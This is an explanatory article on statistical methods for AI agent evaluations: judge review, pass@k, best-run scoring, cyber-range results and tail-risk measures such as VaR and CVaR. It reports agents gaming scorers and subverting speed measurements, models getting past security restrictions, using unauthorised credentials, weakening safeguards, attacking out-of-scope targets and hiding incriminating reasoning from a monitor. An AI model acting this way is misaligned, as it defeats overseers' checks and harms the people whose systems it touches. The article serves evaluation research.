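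People therefore need to review the flagged runs before anyone reports a failure rate or, worse, fits a curve to the apparent failures. Reading 1,100 transcripts is a lot of work, but far less than reading a million. A second AI judge can reduce this work, though both judges may make the same mistakes. In the KernelBench-Verified audit, both judges flagged the same six of 453 kernels, and the manual review found two of the six legitimate. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the judge flagged all ten runs of OpenAI's o3 on one task as cheating, but the author had checked the judge on only a few examples.

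Reviewing only flagged runs removes false alarms but can't find failures that the judge missed. Suppose the judge flags 60 of the 100 harmful runs. A perfect review of its flags would give a failure rate of 0.006% instead of the true 0.01%. The other 40 failures would remain among about 999,000 unflagged runs, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would have about a 4% chance of including one.

Evaluators can estimate how many failures the judge misses by giving it transcripts they already know to be harmful. If it flags 120 out of 200, it probably catches about 60% of failures, and dividing the 60 confirmed failures by 0.6 gives an estimate of 100 failures in total. This works only if the known failures are about as hard to recognise as the ones in the evaluation.

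A faulty scorer can also make a failure look ordinary. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents collect trade records. Its scorer checked the format of a submission and the agent's account of its own work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. An evaluator who inspected only unusual scores would have had no reason to check the invented set.

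### A rule for excluding results

Evaluators who decide what to exclude after seeing the scores can bias the average without intending to. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs, and the evaluator reruns every failure once, in case a server was at fault, and counts the new result instead. The success rate rises to 75%, even if every server worked properly.

A defensible rule for discarding runs is set in advance and based on causes of error instead of scores. For example, an evaluator might commit to rerunning any task during which the logs show a lost connection, whether the agent was doing well or badly. Evaluators can still use extreme scores to choose which runs to inspect first, as long as they inspect the highest, the lowest, and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers should not know which model produced a run.

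HPCAgent-Bench applies the same test to speedups and slowdowns to account for timing noise. Budanaz and colleagues cite a study that re-timed programs from four benchmarks and found that only 6.11% of those labelled as fast were significantly faster than the standard versions. HPCAgent-Bench counts a difference in speed only if it passes a statistical test chosen beforehand, and otherwise records a speedup of 1. Confirmed slowdowns count against the agent. METR instead recorded a speedup of 1 for any task on which every attempt was slower, which makes timing errors more likely to raise the average than to lower it.

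Leaving out a result can also change which tasks an average covers. In PERFOPT-Bench, GLM-5.1 has the highest geometric mean speedup, 9.9, while GPT-5.5 has 9.2 in the same agent software. But GLM-5.1 had no valid result on two tasks where no agent achieved a speedup above 2.3, so those tasks did not lower its average. GPT-5.5 had no valid result on a different task, the one with the discarded 110-fold speedup. On the nine tasks that both completed, GPT-5.5 averages about 13.7 and GLM-5.1 about 9.8.

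Evaluators can avoid this by replacing an invalid result instead of just removing it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) did this when it re-examined Sakana AI's kernels. Its reviewers rejected any kernel that gamed the test and moved on to the next-fastest one for the same task. If no valid kernel is left, the evaluator can count the task as unimproved.

An evaluation report should state how many results the evaluator excluded for each model and why, and give the scores with and without those results. Readers can then see whether the exclusions changed the ranking, and whether one model lost many more results than another. This requires keeping the original data. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a kernel that fails a later check no longer counts as the best, but its measured score stays on record.

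Setting the rules in advance does not help if the scorer measures the wrong thing. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues preregistered a stress test and its scoring method, and the result confirmed their prediction. The effect disappeared when they scored the same runs against the correct records.

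## When should a rare success count in full?

A median or trimmed mean discards an agent's one spectacular run, even if an evaluator has confirmed that it was genuine. This gives the wrong answer when the total value of all the runs matters, when a user can try many times and recognise the best result, or when the capability is dangerous and one success is enough to cause harm.

The investor with hundreds of shops, for example, keeps every rare huge profit, so they need to know the mean profit per shop. But adding up successes can overstate their value when they duplicate one another, as they often do in research.

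Suppose an agent looks for ways to cut a company's computing bill, and two of its 100 runs find the same saving of $50,000. The mean saving is $1,000 per run, but the company can make that saving only once, so it needs to know the probability that at least one run finds the saving.

### pass@k and pass^k

For results that either pass or fail, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt at a task has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

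pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@50 of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A user who stops at the first success will need about 18 of the 50 attempts on average. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%, so it will more likely than not fail at least one of eight customers with the same request.

Independence means the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of another. An agent that keeps notes on its failures may do better on later attempts than the formula predicts. If all 50 attempts share faulty software, they may all fail, and the 92% would be far too high.

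Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas are based on drawing k of the n runs at random. C(n, k) counts all possible draws, C(n − c, k) counts those that contain only failures, and C(c, k) counts those that contain only successes.

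Suppose an agent succeeds in three of ten runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimated pass@5 is about 92%. The estimated pass^5 is zero because only three runs succeeded. Putting the observed success rate of 30% into the simpler formulas would give 83% and 0.2%. The counting formulas are right on average, while the simpler ones give a pass@k that is too low on average and a pass^k that is too high. The counting formulas need at least k runs, so ten runs can't be used to estimate pass@50 directly.

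### Why a task average doesn't fit the formulas

Benchmarks usually publish an average success rate over many tasks, which may differ from p on any given task. Suppose an agent averages 5% over 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance on every task, 50 attempts per task will solve about 92% of them. If it always solves five tasks and never solves the other 95, 50 attempts will solve the same 5% as one attempt. Similarly, an agent that always solves 90 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 10 has a pass^8 of 90%, but using its average as p would give 43%.

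When success rates differ between tasks, putting their average into the formulas makes pass@k too high and pass^k too low. Evaluators have to apply the formulas to each task separately and then average the results.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected enough data to show how large the error can be. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether the agent's fix works. They tested every combination of three models, two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is). They ran each of the 12 combinations on the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

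| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 from the task average | pass^5 | pass^5 from the task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |

The two columns headed "from the task average" show what the simple formulas give when p is set to pass@1. For DeepSWE-preview, they predict that five attempts at each task will solve nearly nine tasks in ten, but the actual figure is just over half.

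The difference between pass@5 and pass^5 is the chance that five attempts at a task include both a success and a failure. It is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2. The paper's introduction describes 24.9 percentage points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but its results section describes that figure as the largest improvement from pass@1 to pass@5.

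Most papers report only one run of the benchmark. Such a paper's score could have differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of the ten repetitions it reported. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical, and then the wording differed slightly. One run went on to search a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical amount of variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine repetitions of the benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

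### Recognising the attempt that worked

A high pass@k helps users only if they can identify a successful attempt. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can run DeepSWE-preview five times and keep a fix that passes. If the programmer can't tell which fixes work, they have to pick one at random, and the chance that it works is 34.4%, the same as for a single run.

An imperfect check can remove much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds 5% of the time, and the user's check accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 100 attempts, the check will accept about five correct answers and nearly five wrong ones. A user who makes up to 50 attempts and keeps the first accepted answer will almost certainly get an answer, but the chance of getting a correct one is only about 51%, compared with 92% with a perfect check.

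### A search for discoveries

Scientific research is a natural case for counting the best run, because people can use a discovery no matter how many attempts failed before it. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) built Agent4Sci for this purpose. It gives an agent the best published machine-learning model for a scientific problem, eight powerful graphics chips and 12 hours to improve the model without human help. Its 20 benchmarks come from 11 fields, including astronomy, genomics and ecology.

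On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents improved on the published model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, 10.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 9.6%. Zhong and colleagues call Agent4Sci a "discovery probe" and don't treat these averages as a ranking, because results vary too much between runs.

To measure the variation, they ran Opus three more times on six of the benchmarks. On five, the improvements were similar each time and came mostly from routine engineering. The sixth, PFDelta, involves predicting how power flows through an electricity grid. The four runs on it reduced the error by 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%. Opus found a less obvious way to set the training objective only in the two better runs.

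The mean of the four runs is 47.9% and the median is 48.5%, but no run came close to either. A laboratory that wants a better power-flow model would use the method behind the 65.3% result. An evaluator can estimate the best result the laboratory could expect from two runs by averaging the better result in each of the six possible pairs, which gives 59.5%. Five of the six pairs include a run that found the insight, so the estimated chance of finding it in two runs is 83%, though four runs are very little evidence for that figure.

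Because of this variation, the averages are also a poor way to rank the models. The published average for Opus includes the 64.4% run. With the 29.4% run instead, it would have been about 8.7%, below Sonnet's.

Agent4Sci's treatment of failures suits a search for discoveries better than a test of reliability. When an agent produced no model to score, Zhong and colleagues repeated the whole run without penalizing the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a model they could score on the first run for only 13 of the 20 benchmarks, and needed 32 runs in all. It needed five runs for TIDMAD, a dark-matter benchmark on which it did better than any other agent. Someone paying for the computing time would want the 12 extra runs counted.

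Picking the best run also requires a trustworthy score. In a pilot with the original research code, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using the test data to choose their settings. In the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues hid the test data and had separate agents do the scoring and auditing, and the auditors flagged no run. The researchers still consider a good score on hidden data an imperfect sign of scientific progress. Even with accurate scoring, the highest of several scores tends to be partly due to luck. On PFDelta, the change in method makes luck an unlikely explanation.

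### Finding a good result and losing it

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) scores similar work more strictly. An agent has two hours and one graphics chip to make a language model answer requests as fast as possible, and it must leave a working server running at the end. The score is the speedup over a basic set-up. If the final server has crashed, answers too inaccurately or breaks the rules, the run counts as 1×, meaning no improvement. Only 117 of 180 runs passed.

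The benchmark paper also rescores each run by the fastest valid server the agent measured at any point in the two hours. The table shows five of the 15 agents, with their ranks in brackets.

| Agent | Final server | Best server during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.08× (1) | 9.44× (1) |
| GLM-5 | 6.20× (2) | 6.36× (5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.16× (3) | 8.12× (2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.22× (7) | 6.81× (4) |
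| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.89× (8) | 7.77× (3) |

Opus 4.6 often found fast configurations and then broke or replaced them, while GLM-5 kept nearly everything it found. The official score is meant to measure "failure-aware expected utility", which is what matters to a customer who will use whatever is running when time runs out. A customer whose own software saves and tests every version could use the best one, and would care more about the last column.

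The fix can be as simple as changing the prompt. In one experiment, the prompt told agents to measure a starting point, change one thing at a time, record each result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of 12 runs, up from 5, and its score rose from 2.25× to 8.61×. Its low score under the ordinary prompt had understated what it could do.

The best result can also be fake, as with the GPU kernels. One agent's server reported a speed of 118 million tokens per second because the agent had subverted the measurement. The server still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers where it needed at least 121.6. An AI judge looks for such cases, and a manual audit of 50 runs found one violation that the judge had missed.

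### One success at a dangerous task

When evaluators test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, failures don't offset successes, because one successful break-in harms a company even if nine others failed. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity reflects this. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The threshold specifies no success rate, so a low average does not by itself keep a model below it. It also doesn't specify how many attempts an evaluator should make before concluding that a model can't carry out such an attack.

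UK AISI tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The median attempt failed, and the average attempt completed 22 steps. AISI later reported that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range in 3 of 10.

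Three successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass@5 of 92%, as in the earlier example, but ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a pass@5 of 29% to over 99%. Zero successes in ten attempts would not be very reassuring either. A model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing all ten, but an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

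By December 2026, the best models no longer needed many attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). When a model succeeds in every completed run, its mean, median and best results are the same.

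The runs were also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but that is the most favourable of 12 results. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, according to AISI's figures. The models ran with their safeguards switched off, and a set-up error gave them a head start.

### When a best-of-many score overstates the risk

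The cost of repeated attempts is a weak reason to discount a rare success. A critic can object that real attackers don't get 50 free attempts, but at $168 per attempt, an attack that worked only 5% of the time would cost about $3,400 per success.

Detection is a better reason for doubt. In its report on Mythos Preview, AISI cautions that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the attack. If each failure has a probability d of doing so, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, then

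chance of ever succeeding = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack, the attacker has less than a 10% chance of ever getting in. Even if only one failure in ten ended the attack, the chance would be about 34%, far below the pass@50 of 92%.

This protects a particular target much better than it protects companies in general. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays a ransom can attack 50 different companies, and an alarm at one may not warn the others. If the criminal picks them at random and the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success is again 92%. Because every attempt is against a new company, the average success rate is the right p here, even if some companies are easy to breach and others are impossible.

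Success can also be hard for the attacker to verify. Someone who breaks into a network usually knows it, but someone with 50 AI-written plans for a difficult laboratory procedure may only be able to find out which ones work by trying them. If that person has the time and materials to try three, and 5% of the plans work, the chance that at least one works is about 14%. The k in pass@k should therefore be the number of attempts the attacker can make and check, which may be far smaller than the number of answers a model can generate.

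Evaluators can also have trouble verifying a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If evaluators count such a run as a success, "solved at least once" can suggest a capability the model doesn't have.

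Publishing average and best-of-many results together lets readers apply their own assumptions about attackers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* does this in part. On one set of simulated attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On 22 narrower tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once, but this result is hard to interpret without the number of attempts per task and their cost.

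A best-of-many score can also underestimate what attackers could achieve, because they can learn from failed attempts, improve their prompts and use more tokens on each run. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so some of its seven failed attempts might have succeeded with a higher limit.

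## How can a model fail less often and still be more dangerous?

When a company releases a new model, it often reports that the model misbehaves less often than the one before. The expected harm also depends on how much damage each failure does and how much people use the model:

expected harm = number of uses × failures per use × average harm per failure

Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one job out of 1,000, each mistake costs $100, and customers give it a million jobs a year. The expected damage is $100,000 a year. Its successor makes a harmful mistake in only one job out of 10,000, but customers trust it with larger accounts, so each mistake costs $10,000, and they give it five million jobs a year. The expected damage is then $5 million a year, 50 times as much as before, even though the failure rate is a tenth of what it was.

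### Rare failures at large scale

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user had one exchange a week with a model, and one exchange in a million went badly wrong, there would be about 1,200 serious failures a week. A successor with half the failure rate and three times as many exchanges would have about 1,800.

A model's failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted per action or per job. A short chat gives a model few chances to fail, while an agent that works for days may take thousands of actions. If an agent does something harmful in one action out of 10,000 and takes 50 actions per job, about 0.5% of its jobs will include a harmful action. If a newer agent has half that rate per action but takes 2,000 actions per job, about 9.5% of its jobs will.

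OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem in an internal model built for very long tasks. Earlier models usually stopped when a security restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying, and in one case it found a way through after an hour. OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it only after adding new tests and a monitor that reviews whole runs instead of single actions.

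### A better-aligned model that poses more risk

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the model the best-aligned it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure, meaning that it behaved most as its developers intended. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on much harder climbs.

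The new model behaved deceptively less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, and testers who tried to misuse it succeeded less than half as often. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Anthropic's automatic monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent, and found none by the final version.

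But Anthropic also observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. In some, the model exposed internal material, used credentials it had not been given, or shut down other people's work. Anthropic argues that a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong and works in ways that are harder for people to follow. Users also give it more freedom and check it less. If the failure rate halves, expected harm still rises when the damage per failure multiplied by the number of uses more than doubles.

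Anthropic's tests had given little warning. The first early version passed a 24-hour alignment review before staff began using it widely. In its regular automated audits, Anthropic had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents happened. On tests that isolated the model's inclinations, every version looked safer than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also reports that the model's reckless actions were rarer than those of earlier models but tended to have more dramatic consequences. That alone doesn't show that a model is more dangerous, because average severity also rises when training removes mostly minor failures. Suppose a model has 990 failures that each do 1 unit of harm and 10 that each do 100. The total harm is 1,990 units, or about 2 per failure. If training removes 900 of the minor failures, the average rises to 10.9, but the total falls to 1,090. Anthropic's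 case for greater risk is stronger because it also rests on the model's abilities and how people use it.

### How the denominator changes the failure rate

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, it reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. It later disclosed that Mythos 5 was one of four Claude models that had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

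The failure rate depends heavily on which runs the evaluator divides by. The table uses figures from Anthropic's assessment of the incidents.

| What the rate covers | Rate |
|---|---|
| All four incidents, among all transcripts in the widest search | 4 in 481 million, or 1 in 120 million |
| The first three incidents, among cybersecurity transcripts with possible internet access | 3 in 141,000, or 1 in 47,000 |
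| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in a simulated copy of such an exercise | About 80% |
| The same for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

A model's overall failure rate may be very low because the model behaves well in dangerous situations, or only because it is rarely in them. Suppose one use in a million puts a model in a situation where it fails 80% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.8 per million uses. If a newer model fails in only 30% of such situations, but users put it in them 100 times as often, its overall failure rate is 30 per million.

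The simulated rates are also uncertain. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% to the real world.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, even though the measured behaviour had improved. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Those four cases would barely affect an average over 481 million transcripts, but they changed the company's view of how severe the consequences could be.

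### Separate rates for minor and severe failures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports minor and severe failures separately. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent, and had GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra each redo the final turn of every task. Another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. An automatic monitor graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

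| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Level 3 | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Level 4 | 0 | 0 |

A single average would have hidden most of the information about severe failures. If OpenAI had counted each minor flag as 1 and each level-3 flag as 3, Sol would have averaged 0.199 per task and Astra 0.138. With 340 level-3 flags instead of 34, Astra would have averaged 0.155. It would still have looked better than Sol, despite having more than four times as many severe failures as Sol.

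At these rates, if employees gave Astra a little over twice as many tasks as they had given Sol, they could expect as many level-3 flags as before. A total can also fall while one kind of failure becomes more common, as happened with Astra's flags for credential searches.

OpenAI describes four of Astra's level-3 cases individually. In each, the model was doing a job the user had requested but went beyond its permissions, for example by weakening a safeguard that stood in the way. A company would not know from the percentages alone that it should restrict what the agent can access.

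These levels don't measure the size of the damage. Level 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, so an agent that carelessly deleted a company's only backup might still receive level 3. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, so a level-3 failure by Astra could do more damage than one by Sol.

Flags may also have fallen partly because the monitor missed some failures. It judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.

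Other tests showed even larger improvements. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a vulnerable service that they were not supposed to touch. Sol made a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Transformer reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated an earlier security incident involving OpenAI's models, finds such sudden drops discouraging. To him, they suggest that OpenAI was "papering over specific problems" instead of removing the underlying cause.

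A test by the UK AI Security Institute gives some support to that reading. In simulated hacking challenges with internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet. When the rules forbade it more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior. An evaluator who saw only the planted-service test would have recorded a failure rate of zero.

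### A severity scale with a ceiling

Evaluators sometimes combine frequency and severity into one safety score. Rabanser and colleagues did this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, across 165 GAIA tasks that involve web research and handling files and 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, although recent leading models broke rules much less often. The most common violation in τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

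An AI judge grades each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, which documents the scores, only the worst violation in each task counts.

The safety score, 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity, is a plain average in another form. If V of N tasks contain a violation, the probability is V/N, and the average severity is the sum of the weights divided by V. The V cancels, leaving

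safety = 1 − (sum of the severity weights) / N

One task can therefore lower the score by at most 1/N, and no disaster can count for more than four minor violations. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks. The first makes five wrong refunds of $100 each, and the second wipes a hospital's records once, which costs $50 million. If the judge grades the refunds as low severity and the lost records as high, the first agent scores 0.99875 and the second 0.999. The second looks safer, although it did 100,000 times as much damage.

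Aggregating the scores differently can't fix this, because the scale caps severity before any averaging begins. Losing one hospital's records and losing a hundred hospitals' records would both have a weight of 1, so even CVaR, which averages only the worst results, would treat them as equally bad.

If evaluators used weights with a much wider range, such as 1, 100 and 10,000, one wrong verdict from the AI judge could outweigh thousands of correct ones, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such judges have reliability problems. The score would also vary far more from one test to the next, because it would depend mostly on whether a rare high-severity violation occurred.

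Setting a separate limit for each level of severity avoids having to choose weights. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. They also plot the number of violations at each level. They cite an engineering example, the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under such a limit, an aircraft can't make up for extra catastrophes by having fewer minor faults. But the number of catastrophes still increases with use. At one catastrophe per billion exchanges, 1.2 billion people having one exchange each per week would still experience about one a week.

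### The case for averages

Averages are easier to compare between models than lists of incidents. OpenAI could compare Sol and Astra because both did the same 54,218 tasks. The number of known incidents, however, depends on how much people use a model and how hard its developer looks for them. Anthropic's first search found three of its four incidents, and the company learned of the fourth only after discovering that it had missed some transcripts.

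Comparing averages also takes fewer runs when they include common failures. With a standard 5% significance test, OpenAI would have needed about 630 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in minor flags, and about 30,000 per model for the difference in level-3 flags.

A vivid incident can also give a false impression of how a model usually behaves. Someone who read only about the incidents with Mythos Preview might conclude that it was more reckless than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's tests found the opposite. A description of the Mythos 5 incident also could not show that later models took harmful actions less often in a similar situation. Showing this required running each model repeatedly and measuring how often it took those actions.

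These advantages apply only to the situations a test includes. Before its four incidents, Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. The company has since added one to its pre-release tests. OpenAI also turned the failures of its long-running model into new evaluations, and found that models that improved on them behaved more safely in use. In September 2026, it also began publishing individual cases, starting with six, as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains. Other developers can use these reports to test how often their own models fail in the same way.

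## Which summaries keep rare severe failures in view?

Evaluators can summarise only the worst results to get a number that is as easy to compare as an average but still reflects rare disasters. They can do this in several ways, and the choice can change which of two models appears safer.

Suppose model A causes 1 unit of harm in 10% of its runs, and model B causes 100 units in 0.1% of its runs. Neither causes any harm in its other runs. Both have a mean harm of 0.1 units per run and a median of 0.

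### Five summaries of the same two models

Let L be the harm done in one run. The exceedance probability is the chance that harm reaches a chosen threshold t:

exceedance probability = P(L ≥ t)

The aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours is a limit on the probability of a severe failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates such probabilities for 12 language models, where the harm is severe resource consumption.

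Value at risk (VaR), a standard measure in finance, starts from a share of runs instead of a level of harm. The 95% VaR is the smallest amount of harm that at least 95% of runs do not exceed, so it is a quantile of the harm:

VaR at level β = the smallest v for which P(L ≤ v) ≥ β

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) here means the average harm across a stated share of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. Chan and colleagues applied CVaR to reinforcement learning.

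Worst-of-k is the expected harm in the worst of k runs. If a model causes harm h with probability p and otherwise none, and the runs are independent, then

worst-of-k = h × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

The maximum is the largest harm in any run of the test. It can't exceed 1 for model A or 100 for model B.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of at least 1 unit of harm | 10% | 0.1% |
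| Chance of at least 10 units of harm | 0% | 0.1% |
| 95% VaR | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | 1 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of runs | 1 | 100 |
| Worst of 10 runs, on average | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Worst of 1,000 runs, on average | 1.0 | 63 |

The exceedance probability is the easiest of these to explain, but its ranking depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 1 unit, A looks a hundred times more dangerous than B, but with a threshold of 10 units, only B looks dangerous. The exceedance probability also doesn't measure how far a failure goes beyond the threshold.

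### Why a quantile can favour the more dangerous model

B is the safer model by the 95% VaR, because all of its harm is in the worst 0.1% of runs, beyond the 95% quantile. Its VaR would still be 0 if each failure did a million units of harm. Raising the level to 99% makes no difference, but just above 99.9%, B's VaR jumps from 0 to 100.

The VaR of a single run can also miss a risk that builds up over many runs. Suppose a company runs B 100 times a day. The 95% VaR of each run is 0, but the chance of at least one failure in a day is 9.5%, so the 95% VaR of the day's total harm is 100.

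*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have. One is that the risk of a combination should never exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. VaR breaks this rule here, because each of the hundred runs has a VaR of 0 but the day's total has a VaR of 100. CVaR obeys it. For the worst 5%, each run of B has a CVaR of 2, so the hundred runs add up to 200, and the CVaR of the day's total is only about 110.

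Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, helped to make CVaR practical by showing how to calculate it without finding the VaR first. If α is the worst share of runs, such as 0.05, then

CVaR = the minimum over a of [a + (average of max(L − a, 0)) / α]

The variable a is like a reserve set aside to cover harm, and the second term is the average harm the reserve doesn't cover, divided by α. For model B and the worst 5%, a reserve of 0 gives 0.1/0.05 = 2, and any larger reserve gives a higher total, so the CVaR is 2. For model A, a reserve of 0 also gives 2, but a reserve of 1 covers all the harm and lowers the total to 1, so the CVaR is 1.

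Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that the distribution has no jumps, meaning that no single value has a positive probability. Under that assumption, CVaR is the average of all losses at or above the VaR. AI tests often break the assumption, because most runs do exactly zero harm. B's 95% VaR is 0, so averaging all losses at or above it includes every run and gives the plain mean, 0.1. Averaging only the losses strictly above the VaR gives 100. The minimum formula gives 2, which is the average of the worst 5%, because one-fiftieth of those runs do 100 units of harm and the rest do none. The follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions with jumps. An evaluator with a finite set of n runs can sort them by harm and average the worst α × n, counting only part of the last run if that number isn't whole.

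### Choosing how much of the tail to average

CVaR can still fail to separate a disaster from a moderate failure if the chosen share of worst runs is too large. Suppose model C causes 10 units of harm in 1% of its runs, so its mean is also 0.1. Over the worst 5% of runs, B and C both have a CVaR of 2, although B's failures are ten times as bad. They also tie over the worst 1%, at 10. Their CVaRs differ only when the share is below 1%. Over the worst 0.1%, for example, B's CVaR is 100 and C's is still 10.

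The tie follows from a general rule, which Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, prove for scores with a fixed best value. If the share of runs that fall short of the best value is smaller than α, the worst α of runs contains every failure, and CVaR depends only on the mean. When harmless runs score 0, the rule is

CVaR = mean / α

When models fail in 1% of runs, the CVaR of the worst 5% ranks them exactly as the mean would. To learn anything more about severity, the evaluator has to choose a share of runs smaller than the failure rate.

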